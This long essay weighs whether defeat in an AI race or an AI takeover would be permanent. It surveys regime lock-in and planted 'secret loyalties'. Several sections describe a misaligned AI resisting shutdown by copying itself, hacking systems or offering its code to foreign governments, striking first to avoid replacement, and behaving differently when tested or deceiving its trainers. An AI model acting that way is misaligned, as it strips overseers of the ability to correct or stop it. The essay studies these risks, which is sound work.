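Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim only that such a regime is feasible, and they say little about whether anyone will build one. They assume that the regime has uncontested military and economic dominance, can produce any number of reliably loyal AI systems, and wants to keep power for as long as possible. Under those conditions, they are especially confident that it could last for millions of years on Earth, because it could halt all progress. They also think it is more likely than not that a society could last a trillion years, unless aliens interfere.

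MacAskill uses a weaker standard, which is whether the victor's values keep shaping the world, even if its government changes a great deal. This doesn't require one state to rule the world, since a country could entrench its regime at home and keep a stable share of world power. If defence became much easier than attack and stayed that way, countries might hold indefinitely whatever they had at the time. A country that lost the AI race would then be safe from conquest but might never regain what it had lost.

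The victor could also become secure in stages. MacAskill describes a government that is very likely to survive for ten years, uses that time to secure the next 20, and then uses those 20 to secure the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The government could last forever only if its risk of falling shrank fast enough. If the risk stayed at 10% in every stage, the government would have about a 35% chance of surviving ten stages, or roughly 10,000 years, and would eventually fall. If the risk started at 10% and halved with each stage, the government would have about an 81% chance of never falling.

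In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), the economist Robin Hanson argues that lock-in would require a single power to keep its values stable and impose them everywhere. He thinks only a sudden intelligence explosion in one place might make this possible, and he doubts that will happen. Caplan wrote in 2008 that it was highly implausible that the first country to make a breakthrough in AI could keep its monopoly long enough to "realign world politics". Whether they are right depends on how quickly rivals can copy the leader. If they are right, the victor never gets the dominance that Finnveden and his co-authors assume.

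### Rulers who quarrel or change their minds

If the AI is obedient, people inside the victorious state may fight over who commands it. After Stalin died, his colleagues arrested and shot Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the security police, largely because they feared he would do the same to them. The stakes would be much higher if the winner of such a struggle could never lose power again. Generals, party leaders and AI executives would all have reason to act before someone else gained permanent control of the AI. A victorious state might therefore be least stable just before its rule became permanent, which could give the defeated country a chance to recover. That chance might be brief, and it would disappear if one faction won outright.

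Factions could return even under MacAskill's copies of Stalin. Finnveden and his co-authors observe that copies of a human mind could come into conflict, because each would pursue its own happiness. Stalin had many of his oldest comrades killed, so copies of him might also turn against each other. An AI built to serve a single goal would be safer for the regime than one built to resemble its founder.

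A world dictator could also give up power later, as MacAskill accepts. *AGI and Lock-in* allows that hardly anyone may want to build an institution that they themselves could not later change. A ruler who could still change the institution would have a very long time in which to do so. To prevent any change, he would have to bind himself as well as everyone else, which he might do if he feared being tricked or persuaded. MacAskill suggests that people may one day be able to alter their own minds so that they could never doubt their religion or party.

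Obedient machines would also protect a reformer. Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in 1964 and stopped public discussion of the party's past mistakes, and hard-liners tried to overthrow Gorbachev in 1991. Neither group could have acted if the army and police had been machines that obeyed the leader. Such AI would greatly increase one person's power either to keep oppressing a defeated country or to stop.

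### Could the enforcers themselves drift?

An AI system that governs a country has to keep learning about the world, and what it learns might change what it wants. Human values seem to be a mixture of habits, intuitions and rules of thumb, any of which experience can alter. Finnveden and his co-authors think AGI's values might be similar. Perfect data storage wouldn't prevent such a change, because the computer would be working correctly when it happened.

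They suggest several defences. The regime could frequently reset its AI systems to a thoroughly tested state. Copies that knew less about a situation could supervise those deeply involved in it. The regime could also put important decisions to a majority vote of many copies. If each of five copies independently had a 1% chance of going wrong, the chance of most of them going wrong would be about one in 100,000.

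But copies of the same AI are not independent, so an argument that corrupts one might corrupt all five. Finnveden and his co-authors would therefore give the copies different summaries of the evidence, presented in different orders, and look for disagreements. If a subject still caused problems, the regime could forbid its systems from thinking about it. At the extreme, it could stop philosophical and technological progress altogether. They think it more likely than not that a regime could eliminate internal drift in practice, though they admit they can't identify every possible source of it.

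These defences also slow a regime's progress. If it stops its AI systems from learning, it will fall behind anyone who doesn't, just as dictatorships that shut out foreign ideas fell behind in the 20th century. It can stagnate safely only if it already controls everyone who might overtake it.

### A loser that keeps its nuclear weapons

The lock-in argument depends on the victor's dominance being uncontested, which it is not if the defeated state still has a working nuclear arsenal. The loser can keep developing AI and might eventually entrench its own regime in the same way. Fearon's reasons for thinking that an arsenal could survive a superintelligent attacker are therefore also reasons to doubt that one state could rule the world forever.

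MacAskill describes an alternative to disarming the loser by force. Two countries could agree to build all their military and police AI to obey a treaty between them. If each could inspect the other's systems well enough to see what they would do, the treaty could bind both indefinitely. The victor might use its lead to get favourable terms, and later governments on the losing side could not break them. But as with the bargain Aschenbrenner proposed, a country whose deterrent still worked would have little reason to accept.

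The deterrent might also weaken once AI was in charge. A nuclear threat works because human leaders don't want to lose their cities. Finnveden and his co-authors expect an AI-run institution with copies all over the world to survive anything short of worldwide destruction. If the victor's rulers had handed control to a system whose only goal was to enforce its constitution, it might be harder to deter than they were. That would give the rulers a good reason to keep control while a rival still had missiles.

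### Germany and Japan after defeat

Germany recovered from defeat in both world wars. After the first, the Treaty of Versailles limited its army to 100,000 men and banned tanks, submarines and an air force. Germany secretly trained pilots and tank crews in the Soviet Union. Allied arms inspectors left in 1927, and in 1935 Hitler announced conscription. Britain and France were probably still strong enough to stop him but chose not to.

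The defeats of 1945 were much more complete. The Allies occupied Germany and Japan, disbanded their armed forces and took over their governments. Even so, Japan regained its sovereignty in 1952 and West Germany regained most of its own in 1955. By the end of the 1960s they had the two largest economies in the non-communist world after the United States.

Germany and Japan recovered quickly after the Second World War largely because the United States wanted them to. American policy at first aimed to keep German industry weak, but Washington soon needed both countries as allies against the Soviet Union. A state that had won an AI race and had no serious rival left would not need such allies, though it might still choose to be generous.

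Germany and Japan did not recover everything. Both still host American troops, neither has nuclear weapons, and neither has tried to challenge America's military position since 1945. They could probably build nuclear weapons, so their subordination is not strictly permanent. But these cases are better evidence that a defeated country can regain freedom and prosperity than that it can catch up with the victor militarily.

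The comparison is most useful for the first few decades after an AI victory, while people still make the decisions. Voters could tire of an occupation, and officials could decide that they needed the loser as an ally. The comparison no longer holds if machines take over enforcement. AI inspectors with the authority to enforce a treaty like Versailles would not have left in 1927, as the Allied inspectors did, and would have kept enforcing it in 1935 whatever the mood in London and Paris.

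### Permanent rule requires AI that stays obedient

Human rulers can outlast every threat to their rule only if their AI enforcers remain loyal. A robot army that no general can turn against its ruler protects that ruler, but if the army pursues goals of its own, no human army is left to oppose it. The copies stored around the world would then protect the AI from the people who made it. If nobody solves the alignment problem, Finnveden and his co-authors expect the world to end up ruled by misaligned AI systems rather than return to ordinary human politics.

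The strongest case for permanent subordination therefore assumes that the victor has solved the alignment problem, which would otherwise lead to an AI takeover. Someone who thinks a Chinese victory would have a 70% chance of leading to permanent Chinese rule can't consistently think the Chinese government would have more than a 30% chance of eventually losing control of its AI for good. The harder someone thinks alignment is, the less they should expect any human government to rule forever.

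The victor might not need to align superhuman AI. Finnveden and his co-authors argue that enforcement requires only AI of about human level, and that a dominant state could use slow and expensive methods to make it safe, because it could ban competing systems. But a state in a close race has to win before it can impose such a ban, and it might win with superhuman AI that it built in a hurry and doesn't fully understand. It could then try to replace those systems with weaker, properly tested ones, but if the superhuman systems were already misaligned, they might prevent this.

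A government could also rely on more limited AI, such as surveillance software and drones that can't make their own plans. *AGI and Lock-in* allows that AI well below human level in some areas might be enough for extreme stability. Such tools would be much less likely to take over, but people would have to run them, and those people could still defect, retire or change their minds. A regime like this might last a century, which would be a terrible defeat for several generations but not a permanent one.

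### An American victor

MacAskill treats an American hegemon as just as able to entrench itself as a Chinese one. He suggests that if the United States won and built its institutions into AI, the country's founders might turn out to have shaped the very distant future. A defeated China could then be permanently subordinated, as Americans fear they would be if China won.

Aschenbrenner fears superintelligence in the hands of a dictator. He also writes that anyone who had it would find it hard to resist crushing opposition, and hopes that Americans can rely on "the wisdom of the Framers". But the constitution the Framers wrote relies on people to uphold it. A president who tried to stay in office after losing an election would need soldiers, police officers and officials to obey him, and enough of them might refuse. Robots that obeyed only the president would remove that check. *The Manhattan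 Trap* therefore warns that a successful American project would probably undermine the democracy it was meant to defend, especially if the government built superintelligence quickly and in secret.

Someone other than the president might seize power. *Here Are The Pathways* lists several ways AI could help someone carry out a coup, including "secret loyalties", which are hidden instructions to serve a particular person or group. An executive or engineer at an AI company might be able to plant them before the government bought the system. Better alignment methods alone would not prevent this, since they would also help the plotter make the AI loyal. The government would have to inspect the systems for hidden loyalties and build its military AI to refuse illegal orders, whoever gave them.

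If American democracy survived a US victory, the country would hold 25 presidential elections over the next century. Any of them could bring in a president who wanted to ease the terms imposed on China. To make China's subordination permanent, Americans would have to prevent their own future voters from reversing it.

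## Is a misaligned AI's takeover harder to undo than defeat by a state?

American voters could one day decide to treat a defeated China better, and a new leader in Beijing could do the same for a defeated America. Critics of racing argue that people would have no similar chance of better treatment under a misaligned superintelligence, because it would have no voters or ageing leader and would have defeated both countries. Their argument is plausible, but it depends on how powerful the AI is when it escapes human control, and it is weaker if the alternative is defeat by a regime with its own superintelligence.

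### The argument

No single critic sets out every step, but one can assemble the argument from several of them:

1. Defeated states have recovered because their people survived, because other countries helped them, or because the victor weakened, split or changed its mind.
2. A human victor usually leaves most of the losers alive, since it needs their work or at least has no reason to kill them all. Its leaders quarrel, die and sometimes think again.
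3. A misaligned superintelligence might not need people, might never age or split, and would have reason to keep its goals as they are.
4. Its victory would defeat every state at once, leaving none to help the others.
5. People are therefore less likely to recover from an AI takeover than from defeat by a state.

In the past, human victors mostly needed their subjects. East Germany built the Berlin Wall in 1961 largely because so many of its workers were leaving. But Nazi officials planned to starve tens of millions of people in the conquered Soviet Union, and a regime with robot workers would need its subjects even less. It would probably still let most of them live, because rulers have generally wanted people to rule. A superintelligence might have no such wish. Rendall and colleagues quote Stephen Hawking, who compared it to someone who has nothing against ants but floods an anthill to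 build a hydroelectric dam. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence would have little use for people even as workers or trading partners, because it could get whatever it wanted more efficiently in other ways.

A misaligned AI is also less likely than a state to change its mind. Mikhail Gorbachev let eastern Europe go because he had come to want something different from what his predecessors wanted. An AI with a fixed goal would have reason to resist any change to that goal, since it would then stop pursuing it. Its values might drift anyway, as those of a dictator's AI enforcers might. But this would help people only if the AI happened to start caring about them, and its values could drift in many other directions.

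Rendall and his co-authors describe three risks of an AI race. As in earlier arms races, a country's rival could overtake it, or the race could start a war. The new risk is that "AI itself wins the race, and all humanity loses". Chinese officials would then be as powerless as American ones. If China instead won with AI that it controlled, more than a billion people would live in the victorious country, and some of them might eventually argue for better treatment of Americans.

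*The Manhattan Trap* reaches a similar conclusion from a premise that supporters of racing already accept. If superintelligence could defeat the armed forces of a great power, it could also defeat those of the country that built it. Someone who fears a Chinese superintelligence because nothing could stop it therefore has the same reason to fear an American one that Americans no longer control.

### Could people just switch it off?

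Rendall and colleagues think people could not switch off a superintelligence that was determined to keep running. It could copy itself across the internet, persuade people to leave it on, or hack into critical systems to gain bargaining power. They also cite the researcher Lukas Gloor, who suggests that it might send its source code to foreign governments with "little to lose and a lot to gain" and promise to help them dominate the world. A government that believed it was about to become permanently subordinate might be tempted to accept. They conclude that people could stop such an AI only before it became superintelligent.

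Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point about learning from mistakes. After an aeroplane crashes, investigators look for the fault and engineers build safer aeroplanes, and developers can learn from the failures of weak AI in the same way. But if an AI able to overpower everyone turned out to be misaligned, nobody could use the lesson. In an interview for the Carnegie Endowment, Bateman and Soares (2025) therefore discuss how the United States, China and other countries could cooperate to stop superintelligence, rather than how they might recover from it.

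Surviving the first AGI would not make people safe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that even if it causes no catastrophe, a later, more powerful system might still be misaligned.

A country falling behind a human rival has more options than one facing a misaligned AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that it could steal the leader's model, sabotage its data centres or even attack them with missiles. Theft wouldn't help against a misaligned AI, because the thief would just get another copy of it. Sabotage and missiles might work while the AI depended on a few large data centres. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also expect better algorithms, better chips and distributed computing to eventually make such centres unnecessary, and people might then not know what to attack.

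### Takeover without extinction

An AI takeover might not kill everyone. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) summarises three kinds of disempowerment described by the philosopher Adam Bales. AI systems could dominate people by actively exercising power over them. They could incapacitate people by undermining people's power to get what they want. Or they could disenfranchise people by playing the key role in deciding humanity's future, though people might still live comfortably.

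If people survived an AI takeover, they might recover. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) calls disempowerment permanent only if the survivors lose their influence and never have a realistic way to regain it. Being powerless at one time doesn't show that they will stay powerless. Hungarians had almost no control over their relations with Moscow in 1957, yet they were free of Moscow's control within a lifetime. But gorillas have lived alongside much more intelligent humans for thousands of years without threatening human dominance.

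Rendall and colleagues compare people facing a superintelligence to gorillas facing humans. Unlike gorillas, people would know what had happened to them, and some would remember how they had built the AI. This knowledge might help them recover if the AI broke down or left part of the world alone, but it would help much less if the AI detected every attempt to build a rival. People who survived a takeover might therefore recover, but their survival alone wouldn't make recovery likely.

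People could also lose power without a sudden takeover. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how AI could replace human labour and judgement little by little in the economy, culture and government. Voting and consumer choices would give people less control, and a state that no longer needed them as workers, taxpayers or soldiers would have less reason to keep them content. A legislature could reverse the process early on by passing a law, but later it might have to shut down the systems that fed and defended the country. People could lose power this way even if every AI did what its user asked. It could also happen inside a victorious state, leaving its people with no more influence than those of the country it defeated.

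### A weak AI might try too early

A misaligned AI might attempt a takeover before it was strong enough to succeed. Rendall and colleagues describe a security dilemma in which people fear that an AI will gain power over them, the AI expects them to shut it down, and each therefore has an incentive to strike first. An AI that expected its developers to replace it soon might act on even a small chance of success, since it would have none once it was replaced.

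Rendall and colleagues also cite a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules to get rewards. Although such rule-breaking is not an attempted takeover, developers can treat it as a warning while they can still retrain the system or shut it down.

More capable systems might not reveal their aims so early, because an AI that could judge its chances well would have reason to wait until it could win. Current models can often tell when someone is testing them, as Rendall and his co-authors point out, and sometimes change their behaviour. The attempts that people defeated would therefore come mostly from weak or impatient systems. Defeating them could also make governments complacent, as Rendall and his co-authors think the long absence of nuclear war has done. Early failures are a good reason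 to consider a successful takeover less likely, especially if people respond by improving security, but they give no reason to expect that people could undo one.

### Could other AIs stop it?

An escaped AI might have to fight other AIs as well as people. *The Manhattan Trap* notes that to have a decisive advantage, a system would have to be able to beat the other leading AIs of its time and any plausible coalition of AIs and armed forces. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that if AI progresses gradually, being one step ahead may not be enough, and a system might need to be 15 steps ahead. They are writing about rival states, but an escaped AI would face the same difficulty. If loyal AIs were only slightly less capable than the escaped one, they could help people find its copies and fix the weaknesses it exploited.

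If AI spreads quickly enough for a defeated state to recover, an escaped AI should also face strong opposition. The evidence that Chinese models are only months behind American ones is therefore reassuring in both cases, though less so if an intelligence explosion would greatly widen the gap.

The other AIs would also have to stay on humanity's side. Rendall and colleagues warn that an aligned AI might not remain aligned if it had to compete with powerful misaligned ones. Several misaligned AIs could also limit each other's power without helping people. European powers competed fiercely in the late 19th century and still divided most of Africa among themselves. Siam, which lay between British and French colonies, lost much territory but kept its independence, partly because both powers found a buffer useful. Humanity might do as well as Siam if rival AIs had a reason to leave it alone.

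Misaligned AIs might cooperate against people. Copies of a single system could probably do this most easily, since they would start with the same goals. AIs trained separately in America and China might have less in common.

### What the losers could still use

East Timor recovered from a defeat that it had almost no chance of reversing alone. Indonesia invaded in 1975 and annexed the territory the following year. The conflict and occupation killed at least 100,000 people in a population of well under a million, but most East Timorese survived, and a small guerrilla force held out in the mountains. Portugal, the former colonial power, kept the dispute before the United Nations. Indonesia's dictator, Suharto, fell in 1998, and his successor allowed a referendum in which nearly four-fifths of voters chose independence. Militias backed by the Indonesian army then rampaged, and an Australian-led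 force intervened. East Timor became independent in 2002.

The table compares how far each of these means of recovery would remain available after defeat by a state and after takeover by a misaligned superintelligence.

| Means of recovery | After defeat by a state | After an AI takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Surviving population | Very likely, unless the victor commits genocide | Uncertain: the AI might kill everyone or leave people alive but powerless |
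| Arms | Possible, if the loser keeps nuclear weapons or can wage a guerrilla war | Possible against a weak AI that depends on known sites; probably useless against a superintelligence |
| Allies | Possible, unless the victor controls them too | No independent states; perhaps some loyal AIs |
| Reform within the victor | Possible while people can still change the regime's policy | Possible only if the AI's goals change in people's favour |
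| Outside help | Possible, unless the victor rules the world | None on Earth |

Nuclear threats would probably deter an escaped AI less than they deter human leaders, for the same reasons that they might not deter a victor's AI enforcers. Some of its copies might be in the country that was threatening to retaliate. But the AI would still need electricity and working computers. Until robots could maintain power stations and chip factories, people could threaten to destroy those facilities or refuse to work there. This may be humanity's best leverage against an AI that took over early, so not every takeover would necessarily be permanent from the first day.

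Whether the losers could get outside help depends as much on the extent of the victory as on who wins. Americans might still find help abroad if China defeated the United States but not India or Europe, but if China ruled the whole world, they would have no more outside help than the survivors of an AI takeover. The argument that an AI takeover would be harder to undo because the AI would defeat both states at once is therefore strong when the alternative is an ordinary defeat, but weaker when the alternative is a world government.

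A human regime might use superintelligence to rule forever, and could begin by shutting down every other AI programme by force. Amadori and colleagues write that this would permanently cement the regime's dominance. That dominance would be about as hard to undo as an AI takeover if the rulers had also given up their own ability to change course.

A takeover by an AI far more capable than people would therefore be harder to undo than defeat by a state whose rulers could still change their minds. But it might be no harder to undo than permanent rule by people who had bound themselves and their successors. A weaker AI might seize a lot of power and then lose it, particularly if it still needed human workers or faced other AIs loyal to people. Rendall and his co-authors say that none of their scenarios is inevitable.

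### Irreversible does not mean worse

Critics of racing sometimes conflate the claim that an AI takeover would be harder to reverse with the claim that it would be worse. Rendall and colleagues write that losing control of superintelligence could be "far worse" than losing the race or provoking a war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say in a footnote that human extinction might be substantially worse than a rival's decisive advantage. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) acknowledges that its model of state behaviour unrealistically treats defeat by a rival as no better than an AI catastrophe, since states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AIs. All three compare how bad the outcomes would be, not how long they would last.

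People who agree that both outcomes would be permanent can also disagree about which is worse. *The Manhattan Trap* describes a "realist" state that cares above all about its own survival, and so counts both total subjection to an enemy and human extinction as worst cases. But the physicist Arthur Compton, discussing the possibility that the first atomic test would destroy the Earth's atmosphere, said it was better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk the end of mankind. Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, gives reasons why rule by a person could be worse than rule by an AI, though he describes the work as a rough research note.

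Irreversibility matters in a different way, because the risk of a permanent loss accumulates. Suppose a country has a 5% chance per decade of losing its independence and, after losing it, a 20% chance per decade of regaining it. In the long run, it will be subordinate about a fifth of the time. If it can never regain its independence, it has a 64% chance of losing it within 200 years and will almost certainly lose it eventually. These figures don't depend on whether the rulers are kind or cruel. Rule by an AI that kept people safe and comfortable but powerless forever would be harder to undo than the Nazi occupation of Poland, but few Poles in 1943 would have preferred the occupation.

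## Would living under a rival's rule be better than an AI takeover?

If defeat by China and an AI takeover would both last forever, the choice between them depends on what life would be like under each. Most of the debate concerns a Chinese victory, since most of the people taking part live in America or countries friendly to it. The victory they usually discuss is an extreme one, in which the Chinese Communist Party controls a superintelligence and uses it to run the world. After a milder defeat Americans would still govern themselves, and almost everyone would prefer that to a takeover that might kill them.

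### What would survive under Chinese rule

The simplest argument for preferring Chinese rule to an AI takeover is that the rulers would be human. They would presumably want humanity to survive, and they would understand why people value food, friendship and children. About one person in six already lives in China, and a Chinese victory would probably leave most of them no less free than before.

One utilitarian who wants America to win still expects average welfare in a Chinese-led future to be fairly high. A superintelligence might make central planning work much better. Tens of millions of people starved during Mao's Great Leap Forward, partly because local officials overstated their harvests, and a government with good enough AI would know how much grain it had. Repression might also ease, because if everyone knew that nobody could overthrow the party, its leaders would have less to fear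 from protests and critical essays. Small drones could stop the few people who turned violent, so the police would have less reason to punish everyone else for speaking.

The second hope is weaker than the first. Authoritarian governments have rarely become less repressive just because they felt secure. China began locking up huge numbers of Uyghurs in 2017, when Uyghur separatists had no realistic prospect of threatening party rule. AI would also make it much easier to check everyone's loyalty, and a party that values conformity for its own sake might do more of this. Even if nobody went to prison for speaking, speech would be worth less if it could never change anything.

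A utilitarian can go further and argue that today's persecution of minorities would hardly affect the value of a future containing trillions of people, most of them culturally Han Chinese. The arithmetic may be correct, but the argument assumes that the problem ends once Tibetan or Uyghur culture disappears, when that disappearance is a large part of the harm. Someone who values freedom or cultural diversity for its own sake will judge a Chinese-led future much more harshly.

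### What it might lose

The more serious objection is that a comfortable future could still be far worse than the best one available. Over the past few centuries, many societies have come to reject slavery, let women vote and take some interest in the suffering of animals. People usually had to argue for these changes for decades while they were unpopular. A government that decides which opinions people may publish could prevent the next such change, and if it ruled the whole world forever, there would be no other country to make the change first.

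This matters most to people who think the future might contain vast numbers of animals or digital minds (software that can feel). If the ruling party decided that their suffering did not count, and never reopened the question, the mistake could outweigh all the good the party did for humans.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a comfortable dictatorship is worth 1. A free society has a 90% chance of also being worth 1 and a 10% chance of discovering how to create a future worth 100. The free society is then worth 10.9 on average, and nearly all of that comes from the 10% chance. If the best possible future were worth only 2, the free society would be worth just 1.1. The objection therefore depends on believing both that some futures are vastly better than a pleasant version of the present and that free societies are much more likely to find them.

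Free societies seem more likely to recognise their moral mistakes, though not overwhelmingly. Taiwan shares much of its culture with the mainland, yet it became a democracy and in 2019 was the first place in Asia to legalise same-sex marriage. This suggests that the obstacle is one-party rule rather than Chinese values. But an autocrat, Alexander II, freed more than 20 million Russian serfs in 1861, four years before the United States abolished slavery. And after two centuries of free debate, Americans still kill about nine billion chickens a year, most of them raised in miserable conditions. Alexander, however, could see how far Russia had fallen behind countries without serfdom, whereas a world government would have no other countries to compare itself with.

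### How different would American rule be?

How bad it would be to lose to China also depends on what people would get if America won. *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* is a forum discussion about AGI under the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) and under the US government (USG). A citizen of neither country started it, wanting to know what life would be like for a foreigner under each.

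One participant preferred China because they expected it to share the wealth from AGI more equally. They argued that American workers had gained little from 50 years of rising productivity, and thought fair distribution was at least 100 times as important as American-style free speech. Another replied that Xi Jinping, China's leader, rejects what he calls "welfarism", tells young people to toughen up through hardship, and prefers to fight recessions by investing in industry rather than giving households money. So it is far from obvious that Xi would hand out the proceeds of superintelligence, although he might become more generous if they were almost unlimited.

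The same reply made a better argument for America, which is that Americans can vote to change course. If AGI put most of them out of work, they could elect a government within four years that paid everyone an income. China might have no comparable opportunity before its arrangements became permanent. This argument assumes that American elections would survive the victory. It is also weaker for people outside America. Nigerians, for example, cannot vote in American elections, and American voters might provide generously for themselves but still neglect Nigeria.

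American rule would probably be better on average than Chinese rule, because more people could object to its mistakes and some of them could vote the government out. The difference might be large if those freedoms lasted, but much of it would disappear if a president or a company executive used AI to rule without facing elections.

Few real decisions are between AGI in America alone and AGI in China alone. As another participant pointed out, policies such as chip controls are more likely to determine whether China gets AGI six to 12 months after America or three to six. Which government is better matters much less to such a decision, unless those extra months would settle who rules the world.

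### Two-fifths and three-fifths

A Chinese win could be bad because China might rule the world, or because it might lose control of its AI while winning. In an online discussion, one commenter attributed perhaps two-fifths of the harm of a Chinese win to a higher risk of AI takeover and three-fifths to a worse far future if no takeover happened. The commenter later clarified that "takeover" meant takeover by a misaligned AI, so the three-fifths includes futures in which the Chinese government uses obedient AI to take over the world.

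These fractions are shares of a loss and don't measure its size. Suppose a future under American leadership is worth 100, a Chinese-led future is worth 50, and an AI takeover is worth 0. If the chance of takeover is 20% when America wins and 40% when China wins, the expected values are 80 and 30. Of the 50 points lost, 20 come from the extra takeover risk and 30 from the worse future, which is the commenter's split. But if the takeover risks are 10% and 12% and the Chinese-led future is worth 97, the split is almost the same and the total loss is less than five points.

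The two-fifths figure may also overstate China's own contribution to the extra risk. The commenter noted that China is most likely to win if the race is close, and a close race probably makes both countries more reckless. Some of the extra risk would then come from the close race rather than from anything specific to Chinese developers.

Chinese developers may add some risk. Participants in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* argued that China has far fewer people studying how to control superintelligence, and that censorship could keep the world from hearing about early accidents, as the authorities suppressed information about the origins of COVID. One of them also cited a 2024 Concordia AI report as evidence that Chinese experts do discuss AI safety, sometimes including human extinction, though less prominently than Americans do.

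The party's desire to keep power might even help, because it should make the government fear an AI that could take control. But officials would have to report bad news to their superiors, which is often risky in one-party states. Before the Chernobyl disaster, Soviet authorities hid known faults in the reactor's design from its operators.

People do not always give the same reasons for fearing a Chinese win. Another commenter in the discussion had heard the same people emphasise takeover risk to some listeners and Chinese values to others.

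### Davidson's case for the machine

All these calculations treat an AI takeover as worth nothing, which Davidson disputes. He leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a takeover by a person or small group using AI, but he is not very confident.

Davidson first compares how people and AI systems acquire their values. Evolution favoured selfishness and cruelty in humans whenever these helped them survive and reproduce, and people still often gain by behaving badly when nobody is looking. Developers, by contrast, try to reward an AI only for good behaviour. They can watch nearly everything it does during training and inspect some of its reasoning. Davidson finds current models more patient, honest and selfless than most people, and expects future ones to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen human would.

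A human ruler might also be vengeful or sadistic. An AI with strange goals could kill people out of indifference, but it would have little reason to hurt them for pleasure. This matters because some fates are worse than death. In an online survey of more than 1,000 people, after researchers removed careless answers, roughly 16–19% of Chinese respondents and 10–14% of Americans consistently endorsed extreme punishment that never ends. Answers to such an abstract question are unreliable, and few of these people would ever run a government. Still, more than a handful of people want their enemies to suffer forever, and a superintelligence could carry out that wish.

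Davidson also gives considerable weight to competence. He expects an AI capable of seizing the world to avoid disastrous mistakes, for example in handling threats from other powerful agents or technologies that could destroy civilisation. But a human ruler could avoid the same mistakes by taking advice from an AI, so competence is a reason to prefer AI takeover only when the ruler would be too proud to listen.

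### What kind of AI would take over?

Davidson recognises that the AI to consider is one that has taken over, not the average AI. Its developers' safety methods would have failed, and its values would probably be worse than its developers hoped. Similarly, a person who seizes control of the world is unlikely to be as kind as the average person.

He suggests that this selection could reverse the ranking, because nobody knows what future AI systems will value and the range of possibilities is so wide. For example, suppose values are scored from 0 to 100, with human scores spread evenly between 40 and 60 and AI scores between 20 and 100. The average AI would score 60 and the average human 50. But if only the worst quarter of each group would seize power, the humans who did so would average 42.5 and the AIs 30. People would then be better off under a human ruler, even though the typical AI has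 better values than the typical human.

Davidson thinks this view is too gloomy about AI. He argues that whether a system seizes power depends mainly on whether it accepts human correction and respects other people's rights, and less on what it ultimately wants. Developers might fail to make an AI obedient but still make it care about human welfare, in which case it would take over because it thought it could do more good that way. He also doubts that an AI's goals would be alien, since he expects AI systems to learn roughly the same concepts humans use.

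Humans who seized control of the world might be much worse than the scores above indicate. Davidson expects them to be self-obsessed and ruthless, with the "dark triad" traits of narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism. Some might improve once in power, because a ruler with total security and unlimited wealth has less to gain from mistreating people.

Davidson's argument applies less well to China than to a lone usurper. If China won the race, the world's ruler might simply be whoever led the country at the time. One-party politics does reward ruthlessness, but rising through a party of about 100 million members is different from plotting to take over the world. The leader would also have colleagues, at least at first, and some of them would have ordinary attachments to their families and country. Davidson's worst cases become more relevant if one man then used the AI to escape his party's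 control.

### Reasons to doubt the friendly AI

The most important weakness in Davidson's case, as he acknowledges, is that he extrapolates from chatbots trained to be helpful, harmless and honest. Developers increasingly train AI on automated tasks, such as writing software, where the reward depends on whether the task succeeds. This may produce a drive to make steady progress, use resources well and avoid anything the task does not require. If an AI with mainly these drives took over, it might fill the future with efficient activity of almost no value to anyone. Davidson still expects such systems to care somewhat about people, because they would also have had some of the chatbots' training.

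The 2026 Hugging Face incident, which happened after he wrote, makes this weakness look more serious. If Rendall and colleagues interpret it correctly, AI systems can already put success ahead of decency. One incident can't show what a superintelligence would do with the world, but it is a reason to give less weight to how pleasant a chatbot is.

An AI can also seem good without being good. Davidson himself says that training rewards AI systems for appearing nice and helpful. While people can check an AI's work, it is hard for the AI to appear helpful without being helpful. Once it knows much more than its trainers, it might get more reward by deceiving them, and they could infer little from its pleasant manner about how it would behave when it no longer needed their approval.

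In the replies to Davidson, a commenter who had spent time at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, said people there had often discussed the question. The commenter also recalled that various LessWrong users had concluded that human takeover was probably better in expectation. This is weak evidence against Davidson, because it is one person's memory of what others thought. The commenter added that, in the note's title, Davidson says only that human takeover "might" be worse, and that people seemed to be reading it as a firmer claim.

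Others argued that the difficulty of alignment affects both how likely a takeover is and how bad it would be. If alignment is fairly easy, an AI that escaped control might still have absorbed most of what its makers wanted, but if it is hard, takeovers will be more common and the AIs that take over will be worse. Most of the probability of takeover therefore comes from cases where alignment is hard, which is where Davidson's hopeful account is least likely to be true. On present evidence, this makes rule by a human government the safer choice for survival.

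### The answer depends on who is asking

A government that cares only about its own survival might see little difference between defeat by a rival and an AI takeover, because either would end its power. But some rulers may be spared even after total defeat, as Hirohito was when he remained emperor for more than 40 years after Japan surrendered to the Allies. American officials who expected similar treatment from China would have a selfish reason to prefer defeat to takeover. If they expected prison or execution, they might gamble on an AI that endangered everyone else. The outcome a government prefers can therefore be a bad guide to its citizens' interests.

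For ordinary citizens, the chance that the AI would kill them matters most. Suppose an American values life under Chinese rule at 60, comfortable life under a benevolent AI at 90, and death under a hostile one at 0. She should prefer the AI only if it has more than a two-thirds chance of being benevolent. A dissident who expected the Chinese government to imprison her might value life under Chinese rule at only 10, and would then prefer the AI if that chance were above one in nine.

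Counting all living people equally strengthens the case for preferring Chinese rule to an AI takeover. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, and most other people have no American freedoms to lose. Many would lose their national independence, and some would lose a good democracy, but a hostile AI could kill all of them. From this standpoint, the gap between American and Chinese rule is probably much smaller than the gap between Chinese rule and extinction.

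Taking a long-run view can reverse this ranking. If the future might contain trillions of beings, the eight billion people alive today are a very small part of it, and the ranking depends on how the winner uses the resources of space. A Chinese government that was kind to humans but never questioned its own doctrine might waste most of those resources. An AI indifferent to welfare would waste nearly all of them, while one with values like those Davidson hopes for might do better than either government.

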